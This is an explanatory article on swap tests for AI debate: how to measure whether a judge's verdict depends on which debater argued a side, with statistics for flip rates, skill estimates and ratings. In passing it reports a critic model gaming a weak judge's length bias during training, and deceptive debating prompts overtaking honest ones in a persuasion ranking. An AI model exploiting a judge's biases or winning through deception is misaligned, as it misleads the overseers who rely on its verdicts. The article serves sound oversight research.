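# Side-Swap and Debater-Strength-Swap Tests for AI Debate

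## What a swap test asks of an AI debate

AI debate is a method for settling a question by having two AI models, called debaters, argue for opposing positions. A judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the exchange and picks one position as the verdict. Researchers study the method mainly as a way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In a swap test, the experimenter checks the verdict by changing something that has no bearing on which position is right, most often which debater argues for which position, and seeing whether the judge still picks the same one. Experimenters can run this check without knowing the correct answers, so it suits moral, policy and strategic questions, for which nobody has a list of them.

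### The debate game and its premise

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the original game. Two agents see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each agent has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case. The paper's example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that decides the choice, not a full comparison of the two places.

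AI debate is meant to extend what people can supervise. People can train a model by demonstration if they can do the task themselves. If they cannot, they can often still grade the result, as with a simulated robot attempting a backflip. But for some tasks, people cannot grade the result unaided because the flaws are too subtle for them to find. In a debate, a second model can point out a flaw and the first can dispute it, and they continue until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a novice cannot rate a champion program's move but can read the score after two such programs finish a game.

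They make the same point with complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem takes. Let *H* be a judge who can do only quick checks (in the technical sense, checks that run in polynomial time), and let *q* be the question. If one agent may offer an argument *x*, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* that *H* accepts", the class known as NP. Add an opponent with a reply *y*, and the form becomes

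∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, there is an argument that *H* accepts whatever the reply. Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". With a number of turns that grows polynomially with the length of the question, the game reaches PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any game of limited length. All this supposes optimal play. "For every *y*" is a strong condition, and an actual debate tries just one *y*, the one the opponent happened to think of. If a poor opponent misses the reply that would have sunk *x*, the judge has no way of knowing, which is why the theory takes the two debaters to be about equally strong.

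AI debate rests on the empirical premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where it holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and training models to win debates should make them honest. Irving and colleagues tested the premise with handwritten digits. One program argued for the true digit and another for a false one, each revealing pixels to a judge program that could see nothing else. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and the honest side won 88.9% of the games when the two opponents chose the six pixels. The debaters could only reveal real pixels, though, whereas debaters who write text can make false statements. Text debates also give the premise some support. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that models win more often when they argue for the correct answer,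 and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found the same across a wider set of tasks. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues caution that developers had trained all these models to be honest, which may have made them poor liars.

In the 2018 version of debate, the agents choose their own answers and may even choose the same one. Khan and colleagues later assigned each debater an answer, which means an experimenter can also swap the answers. They gave both debaters a story that the judge could not read and had them write three rounds of arguments, at most 150 words each, with both writing at the same time. Irving and colleagues also wanted the judge to vote automatically against a debater caught in a lie, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) dropped that rule, so the judge can weigh a lie along with everything else.

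### Judge accuracy, and where it runs out

Researchers usually test debate on questions with known answers and measure judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, AI judges who saw only the question and the two candidate answers were right 48% of the time, and human judges 60%. After reading a debate, AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%.

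The standard comparison is consultancy, a protocol that the 2023 experiments introduced. A single model argues for one position without an opponent, and the judge may question it. Experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores 50%. In the same study, AI judges reached 54% with a consultant and human judges reached 78%, both well below their accuracy with a debate.

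Results on other tasks have been more mixed. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks they tested, but clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate helped on code and logic problems when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. Neither condition held for two of the model pairings, and debate had no effect with them.

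People may gain more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known technologies before and after a debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy brought no improvement. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could plausibly be due to chance. Because results depend so much on the judge and the task, a good score on reading comprehension is not enough reason to trust verdicts about public policy, which would need to be tested separately.

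Judge accuracy cannot do that. Each of the figures above required an answer key, and a question such as "should schools ban smartphones?" has none. Parts of the question are factual, such as how bans affect marks or bullying. The rest requires weighing those effects against a pupil's freedom or a parent's wish to be able to call, and people who agree on every fact may still weigh them differently. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such questions have right answers at all, but either way no one can supply the labels.

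These are also the questions people would most like help with. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained models through debate on mathematics problems and used the answer key only to measure the results. They chose mathematics because answers can be marked, but they list subjective value judgements and tradeoffs among the tasks where oversight methods like debate are most needed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested debate on such questions, using moral dilemmas and contested matters of opinion, and had to measure persuasion instead of judge accuracy.

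The premise about lies is also less reassuring here, because neither supporting nor opposing a ban is in itself a lie. An opponent can expose an invented study or a misquoted figure, but the judge still has to weigh the two sides. Irving and colleagues worried that many judgements require combining several lines of evidence, while a debate follows one line to its end. They also thought it easy to believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs in a picture and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions, since people may hold on to a mistaken moral sentiment despite an argument against it.

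### One question, two debaters, two debates

In the smartphone example, position A is that schools should ban smartphones, and position B is that they should not. Debater S is strong and debater W is weak, meaning that S wins the judge's verdict more often when each has argued both positions on many questions. In the first debate, S argues for A, W argues for B, and the judge picks A.

That verdict has at least two explanations. The case for a ban may be the better one, or S may simply be the better advocate. Reading the transcript again will not separate them, because the stronger case and the stronger debater were on the same side. A side swap pulls them apart. The same two debaters argue the same question before the same judge, but now S argues for B and W argues for A. There are four possible pairs of verdicts:

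| Verdict when S argues A and W argues B | Verdict when S argues B and W argues A | Winner of both debates |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Position A |
| B | B | Position B |
| A | B | Debater S |
| B | A | Debater W |

In the first two rows, the same position wins both debates, so the verdict is stable. That position won once with the weak debater arguing for it, so S's skill cannot be the whole explanation. In the third row, S wins both debates. The judge first endorses a ban and then rejects it, although the experimenter changed only who argued each side. In the fourth row, W wins both debates, so the verdict changes again, this time in favour of the debater who usually loses. This could happen by chance if the judge is nearly undecided, or because the judge distrusts polished performances, or because W is good on this topic and poor on most others. The flip rate is the share of questions on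 which the verdict changes position.

A changed verdict is a warning sign because a policy's merits don't depend on which debater defends it. A school board that held only the first debate would ban phones, and one that held only the second would allow them. If an experimenter had assigned the positions by tossing a coin, the toss would have decided the policy. Each board would also have a well-argued transcript supporting its decision, and couldn't tell from it that the other debate had the opposite result.

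The damage is greater when the verdict serves as a reward in training, because a model rewarded for winning without being right will learn to do more of it. In the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, one copy of a model wrote a solution to a mathematics problem and another copy criticised it before a weaker AI judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge's bias towards length, writing longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem. The researchers restored the balance by capping critiques at 150 words or fewer. They could confirm that the cap worked by comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct answers, which nobody can do for a debate about smartphones.

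Two related tests change other parts of the debate. In a strength swap, the experimenter replaces one debater with a stronger or weaker one and keeps the positions the same. For instance, S might continue to argue for A while a debater as good as S takes over B. In a presentation swap, the judge rereads the arguments from the same debate in a different order or under different labels.

Papers often use "position bias" for a judge's preference for whichever argument comes first or last on the page, which is separate from the position a debater defends. Khan and colleagues controlled for both argument order and assigned position. Their AI judges read each debate twice, with the debaters in reverse order the second time, and in matches between different models the debaters also swapped answers. Carro and colleagues used both controls in their 2025 experiments. Their four models made six pairs,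 and each pair debated every question twice, swapping positions the second time. The judge read each of these twelve debates in both orders, giving 24 verdicts per question. Reordering worked only where both debaters had written at the same time. Where the second had answered the first within a round, the exchange would not have made sense with the reply before the argument.

None of these swaps shows whether a verdict is right. If position A wins both debates, the result may add little to the case for A, because a judge who favoured a ban before reading the debates would have given the same two verdicts. If S wins both, the judge may be at fault for following the better speaker, W may have missed arguments that a stronger debater would have made, or the two positions may be so nearly even that skill decided the outcome.

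## Running a side swap and counting the verdicts

A single pair of debates cannot show that a verdict depends on who argued for it. A judge may also change its verdict because the arguments appear in a different order, or for no visible reason. To tell these apart, an experimenter has each debate judged more than once, repeats some debates without changing anything, and counts the results over many questions.

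### From one question to four verdicts

The experimenter first fixes the question, the wording of the two positions and the judge. If the judge is a model, its version, prompt and sampling settings also stay the same, since changing any of them could alter a verdict by itself. Both debaters get the same number of rounds, word limit and instructions, apart from the position they must defend.

In the smartphone example, S and W swap positions after the first debate and write new arguments for the second without seeing the first transcript. The judge must not see it either, or the second verdict may follow the first.

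The judge then reads each transcript twice, once with the case for the ban first and once with it second. Each question requires two debates and four verdicts, so 100 questions require 200 debates and 400 verdicts. If both readings of a debate favour the same position, the experimenter records that position as the debate's verdict.

If the two readings produce different verdicts, the order on the page decided the outcome. The experimenter can call the debate undecided and leave the question out, or add up the probabilities that a model judge gives each position across both readings and take the larger total. Leaving questions out makes the judge look more consistent than it is. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), order affects judges most when the two candidates are close in quality, so the omitted questions will tend to be close calls, where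 swapping the debaters could easily have changed the verdict too. An experimenter who omits them should at least report how many there were.

The last step is to repeat some runs without changing anything, because judges are not perfectly consistent even with the same input. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), stability varied roughly 40-fold across model judges, and verdicts changed most often when the two candidates were nearly tied. Having the judge reread a transcript measures only this inconsistency. Repeating the whole debate, with S still arguing for the ban, also captures chance differences in what the debaters write. The repeated debate is the fairer comparison because a side swap also produces new arguments.

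A test on legal cases shows that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave model judges 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, with one model-written argument for each party. They tested 20 judge set-ups, some of them the same model with more or less reasoning. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. For comparison, they ran the cases without arguments and recorded how often each judge gave its most common answer.

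With its larger reasoning budget, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its most common answer 92% of the time, and reversing the order changed 11.2% of its verdicts. If a judge gives its usual answer with probability *c*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*c*(1 − *c*), because either run may be the one that differs. For *c* = 0.92 that is about 15%, rather than 8%, so noise could account for all of Gemini's changed verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, which would make two runs disagree on about 6% of cases, but reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts, so order probably did affect that judge. Repeating the prompts with the arguments included would have given a firmer baseline for both.

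### Counting the flips

The table shows invented results for 100 questions. In every debate, the judge's two readings agreed.

| Result of the two debates | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Position A wins twice | 40 |
| Position B wins twice | 32 |
| Debater S wins twice | 21 |
| Debater W wins twice | 7 |

The verdict is stable on 72 questions and changes on 28, so the flip rate is 28%. In general, if *n*<sub>S</sub> is the number of questions on which S wins twice, *n*<sub>W</sub> the number on which W wins twice, and *N* the number of questions,

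flip rate = (*n*<sub>S</sub> + *n*<sub>W</sub>) / *N*.

Reporting *n*<sub>S</sub> and *n*<sub>W</sub> separately also helps, because chance and skill affect them differently. Suppose the experimenter repeats the first debate on all 100 questions, with S arguing for A again, and the verdict changes on 12 of them. A judge who is close to undecided is as likely to pick A and then B as to pick B and then A, so noise of this size should produce about six double wins for S and six for W in the side swap.

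W's seven double wins are close to that number, but S's 21 are well above it. If S and W were equally persuasive, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 such experiments. Most of the flips beyond the ordinary noise therefore seem to come from S's advantage with this judge. The calculation treats the questions as independent, so twenty rewordings of the smartphone question should not count as twenty questions.

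For questions with a right answer, the flip rate also limits how accurate the judge can be. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) makes this point about presentation swaps, where a "position flip" is a verdict that changes when the judge sees the candidates in the other order. When the verdict flips between two candidates, one verdict is right and the other is wrong, so the judge's accuracy on that pair is exactly 50%. The same is true of a side swap. In the invented example, even if all 72 stable verdicts are correct, average accuracy over the two debates can't exceed 72% plus half of 28%, or 86%. An experimenter can calculate this maximum without an answer key. A low flip rate doesn't guarantee high accuracy, though, because all 72 stable verdicts could be wrong.

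### Ranking debaters and checking verdicts

Researchers can rank debaters by averaging each debater's results over the positions, so that nobody gains from having the easier case. They can use the same debates to check a verdict by averaging each position's results over the debaters instead.

Khan and colleagues did the first. They define a debater's win rate as the share of questions on which the judge picks the answer that the debater defended. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they exchange the answers and take the mean. For S, this position-averaged win rate is

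*ω̄*<sub>S</sub> = ½ (*ω*<sub>S for A</sub> + *ω*<sub>S for B</sub>),

where the first term is S's win rate when arguing for A and the second its win rate when arguing for B. They call S more persuasive than W if the average is above one half, and they use such averages to fit a rating for each debater.

The average follows directly from the counts in the table. Whenever the verdict is stable, S wins one debate and W wins the other, so those questions cancel out. That leaves

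*ω̄*<sub>S</sub> = ½ + (*n*<sub>S</sub> − *n*<sub>W</sub>) / 2*N*.

In the example, S wins 57% of the debates. The win rate depends on the difference between the two counts, while the flip rate depends on their sum, so two judges can have the same win rate for S but very different flip rates. With another judge, S wins twice on 44 questions and W wins twice on 30. S's win rate is again 57%, but the flip rate is 74%. Both judges would rank S and W the same way, although the second judge's verdicts on the questions would be nearly useless.

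Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, balanced their matches more fully. Their competitors were prompts for the same model, each describing a debating strategy, such as using statistics or inventing data. In each generation, the researchers dropped the lower-rated half and had a model write new variants of the rest. Each match between two prompts consisted of four debates. Each prompt argued for the correct answer twice and the incorrect answer twice, speaking first once and second once in each role. The researchers then added up the log probabilities of winning that the judge gave each prompt, and the prompt with the higher total won the match.

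This is a sensible way to rank strategies, because neither competitor gets the easier answer or the opening speech more often, and a close win counts for less than a decisive one. But the total doesn't show which position won, so nobody can tell from a match result whether the judge chose the right answer. A prompt also gains as much from making the wrong answer convincing as from making the right one convincing. In one run, prompts based on logic and data led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two. Higher-rated prompts still tended to go with higher judge accuracy in the study, so the ranking did not simply reward deception.

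Averages can also hide an unreliable judge. Suttle and Lillis randomly assign two models to the parties and measure a judge's persuadability by how far one model's win rate against the other is from 50%. In the notation above, that distance is |*n*<sub>S</sub> − *n*<sub>W</sub>| / 2*N*, so a judge scores zero if S wins both debates in a pair as often as W does, however often that happens. They warn that a judge may score low because it sticks to its own view of each case or because it can't tell strong arguments from weak ones.

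GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability of all the researchers' judges. Yet it changed 58% of its verdicts when they reversed the order, whereas random verdicts would have changed only about half the time. When they gave it a single argument against its earlier decision, it reversed that decision in 82% of trials, so its verdicts were plainly not firm. A win rate near 50% made the judge look hard to sway, but a flip rate would have exposed this weakness.

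An experimenter checking verdicts therefore records, for each question, whether position A won both debates, one or neither. The verdict is stable if A won both or neither, and it flipped if A won only one. Averaging A's wins across questions would make little sense, because "A" might stand for a phone ban on one question and a lower voting age on the next.

### Who debated better, and which position is right

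The flip rate tests the verdict only if the judge decides which position is right. Judges in debate competitions often decide who debated better, and then a changed verdict can be the expected result. If S is a much better debater, a good judge of debating should name S the winner of both debates, so the winning position changes when S switches sides.

Lech Mazur's LLM Debate Benchmark uses judges of debating in this sense. Its June 2026 snapshot covers 1,569 matchups between language models, each consisting of two debates with the sides exchanged, for a total of 3,138 debates. In one matchup about location data, GPT-5.4 argued both sides and won all four judge decisions. This is a clear result for a benchmark of debating skill, and the swap strengthens it by ruling out an easier side as the explanation. If the same judges had been deciding location-data policy, they would have supported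 one policy in the first debate and its opposite in the second.

The two questions can have different answers. A judge may think that S argued better in both smartphone debates and also that a ban is a mistake. The experimenter should decide in advance which question the judge will answer and state it plainly in the prompt. Suttle and Lillis told their judges to decide each case as a court in that country would, and Khan and colleagues told theirs to pick the correct answer. Reedi and colleagues describe a judge who decides which debater presented the stronger case *and* has the right answer. That wording leaves the judge without guidance when the stronger case supports the wrong answer.

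Even when people say separately who won a debate and what they think of the motion, one answer may influence the other. *This House Debates AI* reports 100 Oxford-style debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a language model, and 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each debate, choosing a winner and giving their own stance on the motion before and after. The model won 51.2% of the time. It generally scored higher than the humans on clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same on convincingness and evidence. Raters' stances tended to move towards the side they had judged the winner, whether the model or a human had argued for it.

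The raters may have chosen as winner the side that had persuaded them, or they may have moved towards a position because its defender had performed well. A side swap could help distinguish these explanations. If the raters' stances moved towards S's position in both debates, S's performance would be the likelier cause, but if they moved towards a ban both times, that would point to the arguments for a ban. For a test of oversight, the raters' final stance is more useful than their choice of winner because their stance would shape a decision about the policy.

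### Order, labels and length

A judge who favours one place on the page can produce what looks like either result of a side swap. If the case for position A comes first in both debates, a judge who favours whatever comes first will pick A twice, and the verdict will look stable. If S comes first in both debates, the same judge will pick S twice, and S will look like the better debater. Having the judge read each transcript in both orders guards against both mistakes.

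Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, studied such effects in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. They used written debates between people on debate.org, where audience votes had already decided the winners. They could not ask the debaters to exchange sides, so they balanced the sample. The side in favour had the last word in one part of the sample, and the side against had it in the other. Each side had won half the debates in each part.

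With the two sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 named the side in favour as the winner in 389 of 642 verdicts (61%) when that side spoke last, but in only 215 of 642 (33%) when the other side did. Audiences had given the side in favour half the wins in both cases. Both models tended to favour the side that spoke last and, separately, the candidate listed second in the prompt's question about who won. The experimenter therefore has to vary the order of the options in the judge's prompt as well as the order of the speeches.

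Order still affects newer judges, though by widely varying amounts. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 model judges on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. It measured how far the share of wins for the answer in a given position was from one half. The result was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model. Frontier models and models that reason before answering generally scored lower. However, the researchers had expected three reasoning models to score below 0.05, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

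Judges also don't all lean the same way. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare summaries in both orders and looked at the comparisons in which order affected the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 of these, and it chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in one. DeepSeek V4 Flash had only 142, and it chose the second summary both times in 68 and the first both times in 38. In Suttle and Lillis's legal cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned only mildly towards the second party, choosing the first 41% of the time. An experimenter therefore can't measure a judge's order bias on one task and subtract the same amount on another.

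A judge with no overall lean can still be inconsistent. In the same legal cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning chose the first party 49.6% of the time, yet reversing the order changed 27% of its verdicts. The changes towards the first party and those towards the second cancelled out. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* separates "position consistency", which is how often a verdict stays the same when the order is reversed, from "preference fairness", which is how evenly the changes are split between the two positions. Consistency is the more direct check for a side swap.

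Labels cause a similar problem. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 preferred the label "B" to "A", and it preferred "−1" to "1" strongly enough to outweigh its preference for the last speaker. It agreed with the audience's verdict 72% of the time when the labels were "1" and "−1", and 82% of the time when they were "A" and "B". The labels "P" and "C" produced no significant preference. A preference for a label will look like a stable verdict if that label always goes with the smartphone ban, and like skill if it always goes with S. The experimenter can exchange the labels between readings, or use neutral ones and check that exchanging them makes no difference.

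Length is harder to deal with because a debater who writes long arguments on one side usually does so on the other. If S writes longer arguments than W and the judge favours long arguments, S will win from both sides, and reordering or relabelling the arguments won't show why. Word limits are the usual remedy. Khan and colleagues capped the whole transcript at 900 words and Reedi and colleagues at 600. A limit doesn't guarantee equal lengths, so an experimenter should also check whether the longer side wins more often.

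Prompting may reduce length bias more than position bias. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) had models judge the strength of arguments in a debate, given which arguments attacked or supported which others. With a plain prompt, the models were sensitive to both the length and the position of an argument. Adding worked examples to the prompt reduced the effect of length but not of position.

### When the debaters answer each other

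Reading a transcript in both orders works only for simultaneous debates, in which both debaters write at the same time. In a sequential debate, the second speaker replies to the first within the same round, so a judge who reads the reply first may find it confusing and mark it down.

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* reports a related test in which the researchers put each debate's arguments in five random orders but kept the record of which argument attacked or supported which. Llama 3 70B generally became worse at judging the arguments' strength, apparently because it had relied on the natural flow of the conversation to follow these relations. A verdict that changes after such a rearrangement may show only that the transcript has become harder to understand.

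To vary the order in a sequential debate, the experimenter has to hold a new debate with the other debater opening. That changes what the debaters write as well as what the judge reads first. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) studied the effect of speaking order in groups of two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. Each group discussed questions with known answers, speaking in turn for four rounds, and then settled the answer by majority vote, without a judge. The researchers ran ten combinations of models on 798 questions, with the strong model speaking either before or after the two weak ones.

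When the strong model spoke first, it had more influence and the group was more accurate. This may be partly because two weak models could otherwise agree with each other before it spoke, which can't happen in a debate between two models. Xu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers rearranged viewpoints that agents had already written independently, and the later viewpoints had more influence. Evidently, reordering finished text and changing who speaks first can have opposite effects, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other.

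The effect may also fade during a debate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), language models playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent discussed abortion, climate change and gun violence in all six speaking orders. Early on, all three agents expressed more right-leaning attitudes when the Republican opened and more left-leaning ones when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes tended to be the same regardless of who had opened. However, the experiment measured the attitudes of the agents, not those of a judge, who may still be influenced by the opening rounds when reading the whole transcript.

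Speaking order affects human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judging AI debates were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in debates where the experimenters had not planted a cognitive bias, at 75% against 32%, though this came from only 72 judgements. The experimenters had balanced the speaking order, so they could measure its effect separately from the effect of being correct. If the correct side had always spoken first, the judges would have looked far more reliable than they were. In the 2025 experiments of Carro and colleagues, the second speaker had the advantage instead.

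A sequential side swap therefore needs four debates per question instead of two. S argues for A twice, speaking first in one debate and second in the other, and then does the same for B. Reedi and colleagues used this design for their rankings. It gives four verdicts per question, as do two simultaneous debates read in both orders, but requires twice as many debates. For a test of oversight, the four verdicts should stay separate, because the experimenter can't tell from their total whether a flip followed the debater or the opening speech.

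### A single score for all the changes

Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose one measure that would cover side swaps along with several of these other checks. They call it procedural invariance. An experimenter reruns a debate with changes that ought not to matter, such as different roles, a different speaking order, different names for the participants or a different random seed. If *V* is the original verdict and *V*<sup>π</sup> the verdict after a change π drawn from the chosen set Π, the score is

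*CR* = 1 − Pr<sub>π∈Π</sub>[*V*<sup>π</sup> ≠ *V*].

A debate scores 1 if its verdict never changes and 0.75 if the verdict changes in a quarter of the reruns. The measure is only a proposal so far, and Chang and Chang report no results for it.

The average score depends on which changes go into the set. In the invented example above, exchanging the debaters changed 28% of the verdicts, and repeating the debate unchanged altered 12%. An equal mix of side swaps and repeats would give an average score of 0.80. With three repeats for every side swap, the score would rise to 0.84, even though the judge and the debaters had not changed. The separate rates are more informative because the gap between 28% and 12% is the evidence that the debater matters.

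A judge could also get a perfect score by ignoring the debate and answering from its prior. Chang and Chang propose a companion measure that would detect this. The verdict should change when the experimenter removes decisive evidence from the debate record, but not when the experimenter removes only rhetoric.

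## Separating the effect of the debater from the effect of the position

S may win both debates on many questions either because S is a much better debater or because the positions are so close that a small difference in skill decides the verdict. The flip rate does not distinguish these cases, but a simple statistical model can do so by assigning one number to the debater and one to the position and specifying how they combine.

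### Two numbers behind a verdict

The model uses log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A position that wins 75% of its debates has odds of 3 and log-odds of about 1.1. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 25% chance has log-odds of about −1.1. Effects can be added in log-odds because log-odds have no upper or lower limit, whereas skill can't add ten percentage points to a position that already wins 98% of its debates.

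Let *b* be the advantage of position A and *d* the advantage of debater S over W. Then

log-odds that A wins = *b* + *d* when S argues for A,

log-odds that A wins = *b* − *d* when W argues for A.

*d* would be 0 if the two debaters were equally good, and *b* would be 0 if the positions were equally easy to defend.

Suppose *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.5. When S argues for A, the log-odds that A wins are 1.5, a probability of 82%. When W argues for A, they are 0.5, a probability of 62%. S wins both debates if A wins the first and loses the second, which happens on 31% of questions (0.82 × 0.38). W wins both on 11% (0.18 × 0.62). The verdict is stable on the other 58%. The table repeats the calculation for three values of *b*, with *d* = 0.5.

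| *b* | A wins when S argues for it | A wins when W argues for it | Stable verdict | S wins twice | W wins twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 38% | 47% | 39% | 14% |
| 1 | 82% | 62% | 58% | 31% | 11% |
| 3 | 97% | 92% | 90% | 7% | 3% |

S is better than W by the same amount in every row, yet the flip rate falls from 53% to 10%. A difference in flip rates between two sets of questions may therefore reflect a difference in how lopsided the questions are. A high flip rate also doesn't show that skill matters, since a judge who decides by coin toss has a flip rate of 50% and no skill effect.

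Most of the flips in the table are also noise. When *b* = 1 and the experimenter repeats each debate without swapping the debaters, two runs with S arguing for A disagree 30% of the time, and two runs with W arguing for A disagree 47% of the time. The average is 38%, compared with 42% when the debaters are swapped. An experimenter who repeated only the first arrangement would take 30% as the noise level and attribute 12 percentage points to the debaters instead of 4. The baseline should therefore include unchanged repeats of both arrangements.

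### The ratio of double wins

The two kinds of flip contain a cleaner measure of skill. Let *P*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that A wins when S argues for it, and *P*<sub>2</sub> the probability that A wins when W does. S wins twice with probability *P*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *P*<sub>2</sub>), and W wins twice with probability (1 − *P*<sub>1</sub>)*P*<sub>2</sub>. Dividing one by the other gives the odds in the first debate over the odds in the second:

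*P*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *P*<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>1</sub>)*P*<sub>2</sub> = *e*<sup>*b* + *d*</sup> / *e*<sup>*b* − *d*</sup> = *e*<sup>2*d*</sup>.

The position's advantage has dropped out. In each row of the table S wins twice about 2.7 times as often as W, because *e*<sup>2 × 0.5</sup> is 2.718. (The last row looks slightly off only because of rounding.) Since *b* cancels on every question separately, the questions can differ in *b* as much as they like, and it makes no difference which position the experimenter calls A. The estimate of skill, from the counts collected in a side swap, is

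*d* = ½ ln(*n*<sub>S</sub> / *n*<sub>W</sub>).

In the invented results for 100 questions, S won both debates on 21 questions and W won both on 7, so *d* is about 0.55. With the second invented judge, S won both on 44 and W on 30, so *d* is only 0.19. S won 57% of the debates with each judge, but the first judge responded far more to the difference between the debaters, and the second was mostly noisy.

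McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, rests on the same idea. A medical researcher might use it to compare patients' symptoms before and after a treatment. The test ignores every pair in which nothing changed and checks whether the remaining pairs changed in one direction more often than a fair coin would allow. Here the pairs that changed are the flips, and the coin stands for two equally persuasive debaters. With many flips, the experimenter can compare

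(*n*<sub>S</sub> − *n*<sub>W</sub>)<sup>2</sup> / (*n*<sub>S</sub> + *n*<sub>W</sub>)

with a chi-squared distribution, the usual reference for counts. With few, it is better to calculate the coin's probabilities exactly. The earlier figure of once in 80 for a split of 21 to 7 is the exact version of the test.

Ignoring the pairing would have discarded much of that evidence. S won 114 of the 200 debates, and 200 tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven about once in 18 attempts. That comparison assumes that each debate could have gone either way, independently of the others. But each of the 72 stable questions gave S exactly one win, whatever S's skill, so those questions added no random variation to S's total.

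### How many questions are enough

Only the flips count towards the test, and a small study has few of them. With 20 questions, *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, an experimenter can expect about eight flips, six won by S and two by W. Equally good debaters would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. Raising *b* to 3 reduces the expected number of flips to about two. With five or fewer flips, the result can't reach the conventional 5% significance level, even if S wins all of them.

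To have an 80% chance of detecting *d* = 0.5 at that level, an experimenter needs about 37 flips, which takes roughly 70 questions if *b* is 0, 90 if it is 1, and 370 if it is 3. The test needs the most questions when one position is clearly stronger, although the verdicts on such questions are the most stable.

Even with the 100 invented questions, the usual 95% confidence interval for *d* is wide, from about 0.12 to 0.98, so S might be barely better than W or much better.

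A large difference in skill can be detected with fewer questions. Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, held 5,500 debates among eleven models, with each pair meeting on only 50 exam questions. One model defended the official answer and the other defended an alternative it chose, and then they swapped roles. Stronger models typically won 70–90% of their debates against weaker ones. When Mistral 7B, the weakest, defended the official answer against DeepSeek V3, it won 10% of the time. A 10% chance is a log-odds of −2.2, so DeepSeek's advantage in skill exceeded the advantage of having the correct answer by 2.2. Fifty questions are plenty to detect a gap of that size, but they could easily miss one of 0.5.

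### Turning the difference into a rating

With more than two debaters, the experimenter can assign each a strength and let *d* be the difference between the strengths of any two. Without the position's advantage *b*, this is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds that one competitor beats another equal the difference in their strengths. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve but scale it so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. One unit of log-odds is therefore 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, and *d* = 0.5 is about 87 points.

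Khan and colleagues averaged win rates over positions, then fit Elo ratings by minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual win rates. A second rating system, TrueSkill, gave the same ranking. But *b* still affects the size of the rating gaps after averaging. In the three rows of the table above, S wins 62.2%, 59.8% and 52.3% of all debates, and Elo ratings fitted to those averages would put S ahead by 87, 69 and 16 points.

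The fitted rating predicts how often S will win over a similar set of questions, while *d* measures how far S can move the verdict on one of them. The same two debaters will show a smaller Elo gap on a set of lopsided questions than on a set of close ones, so Elo gaps from the two sets are not directly comparable.

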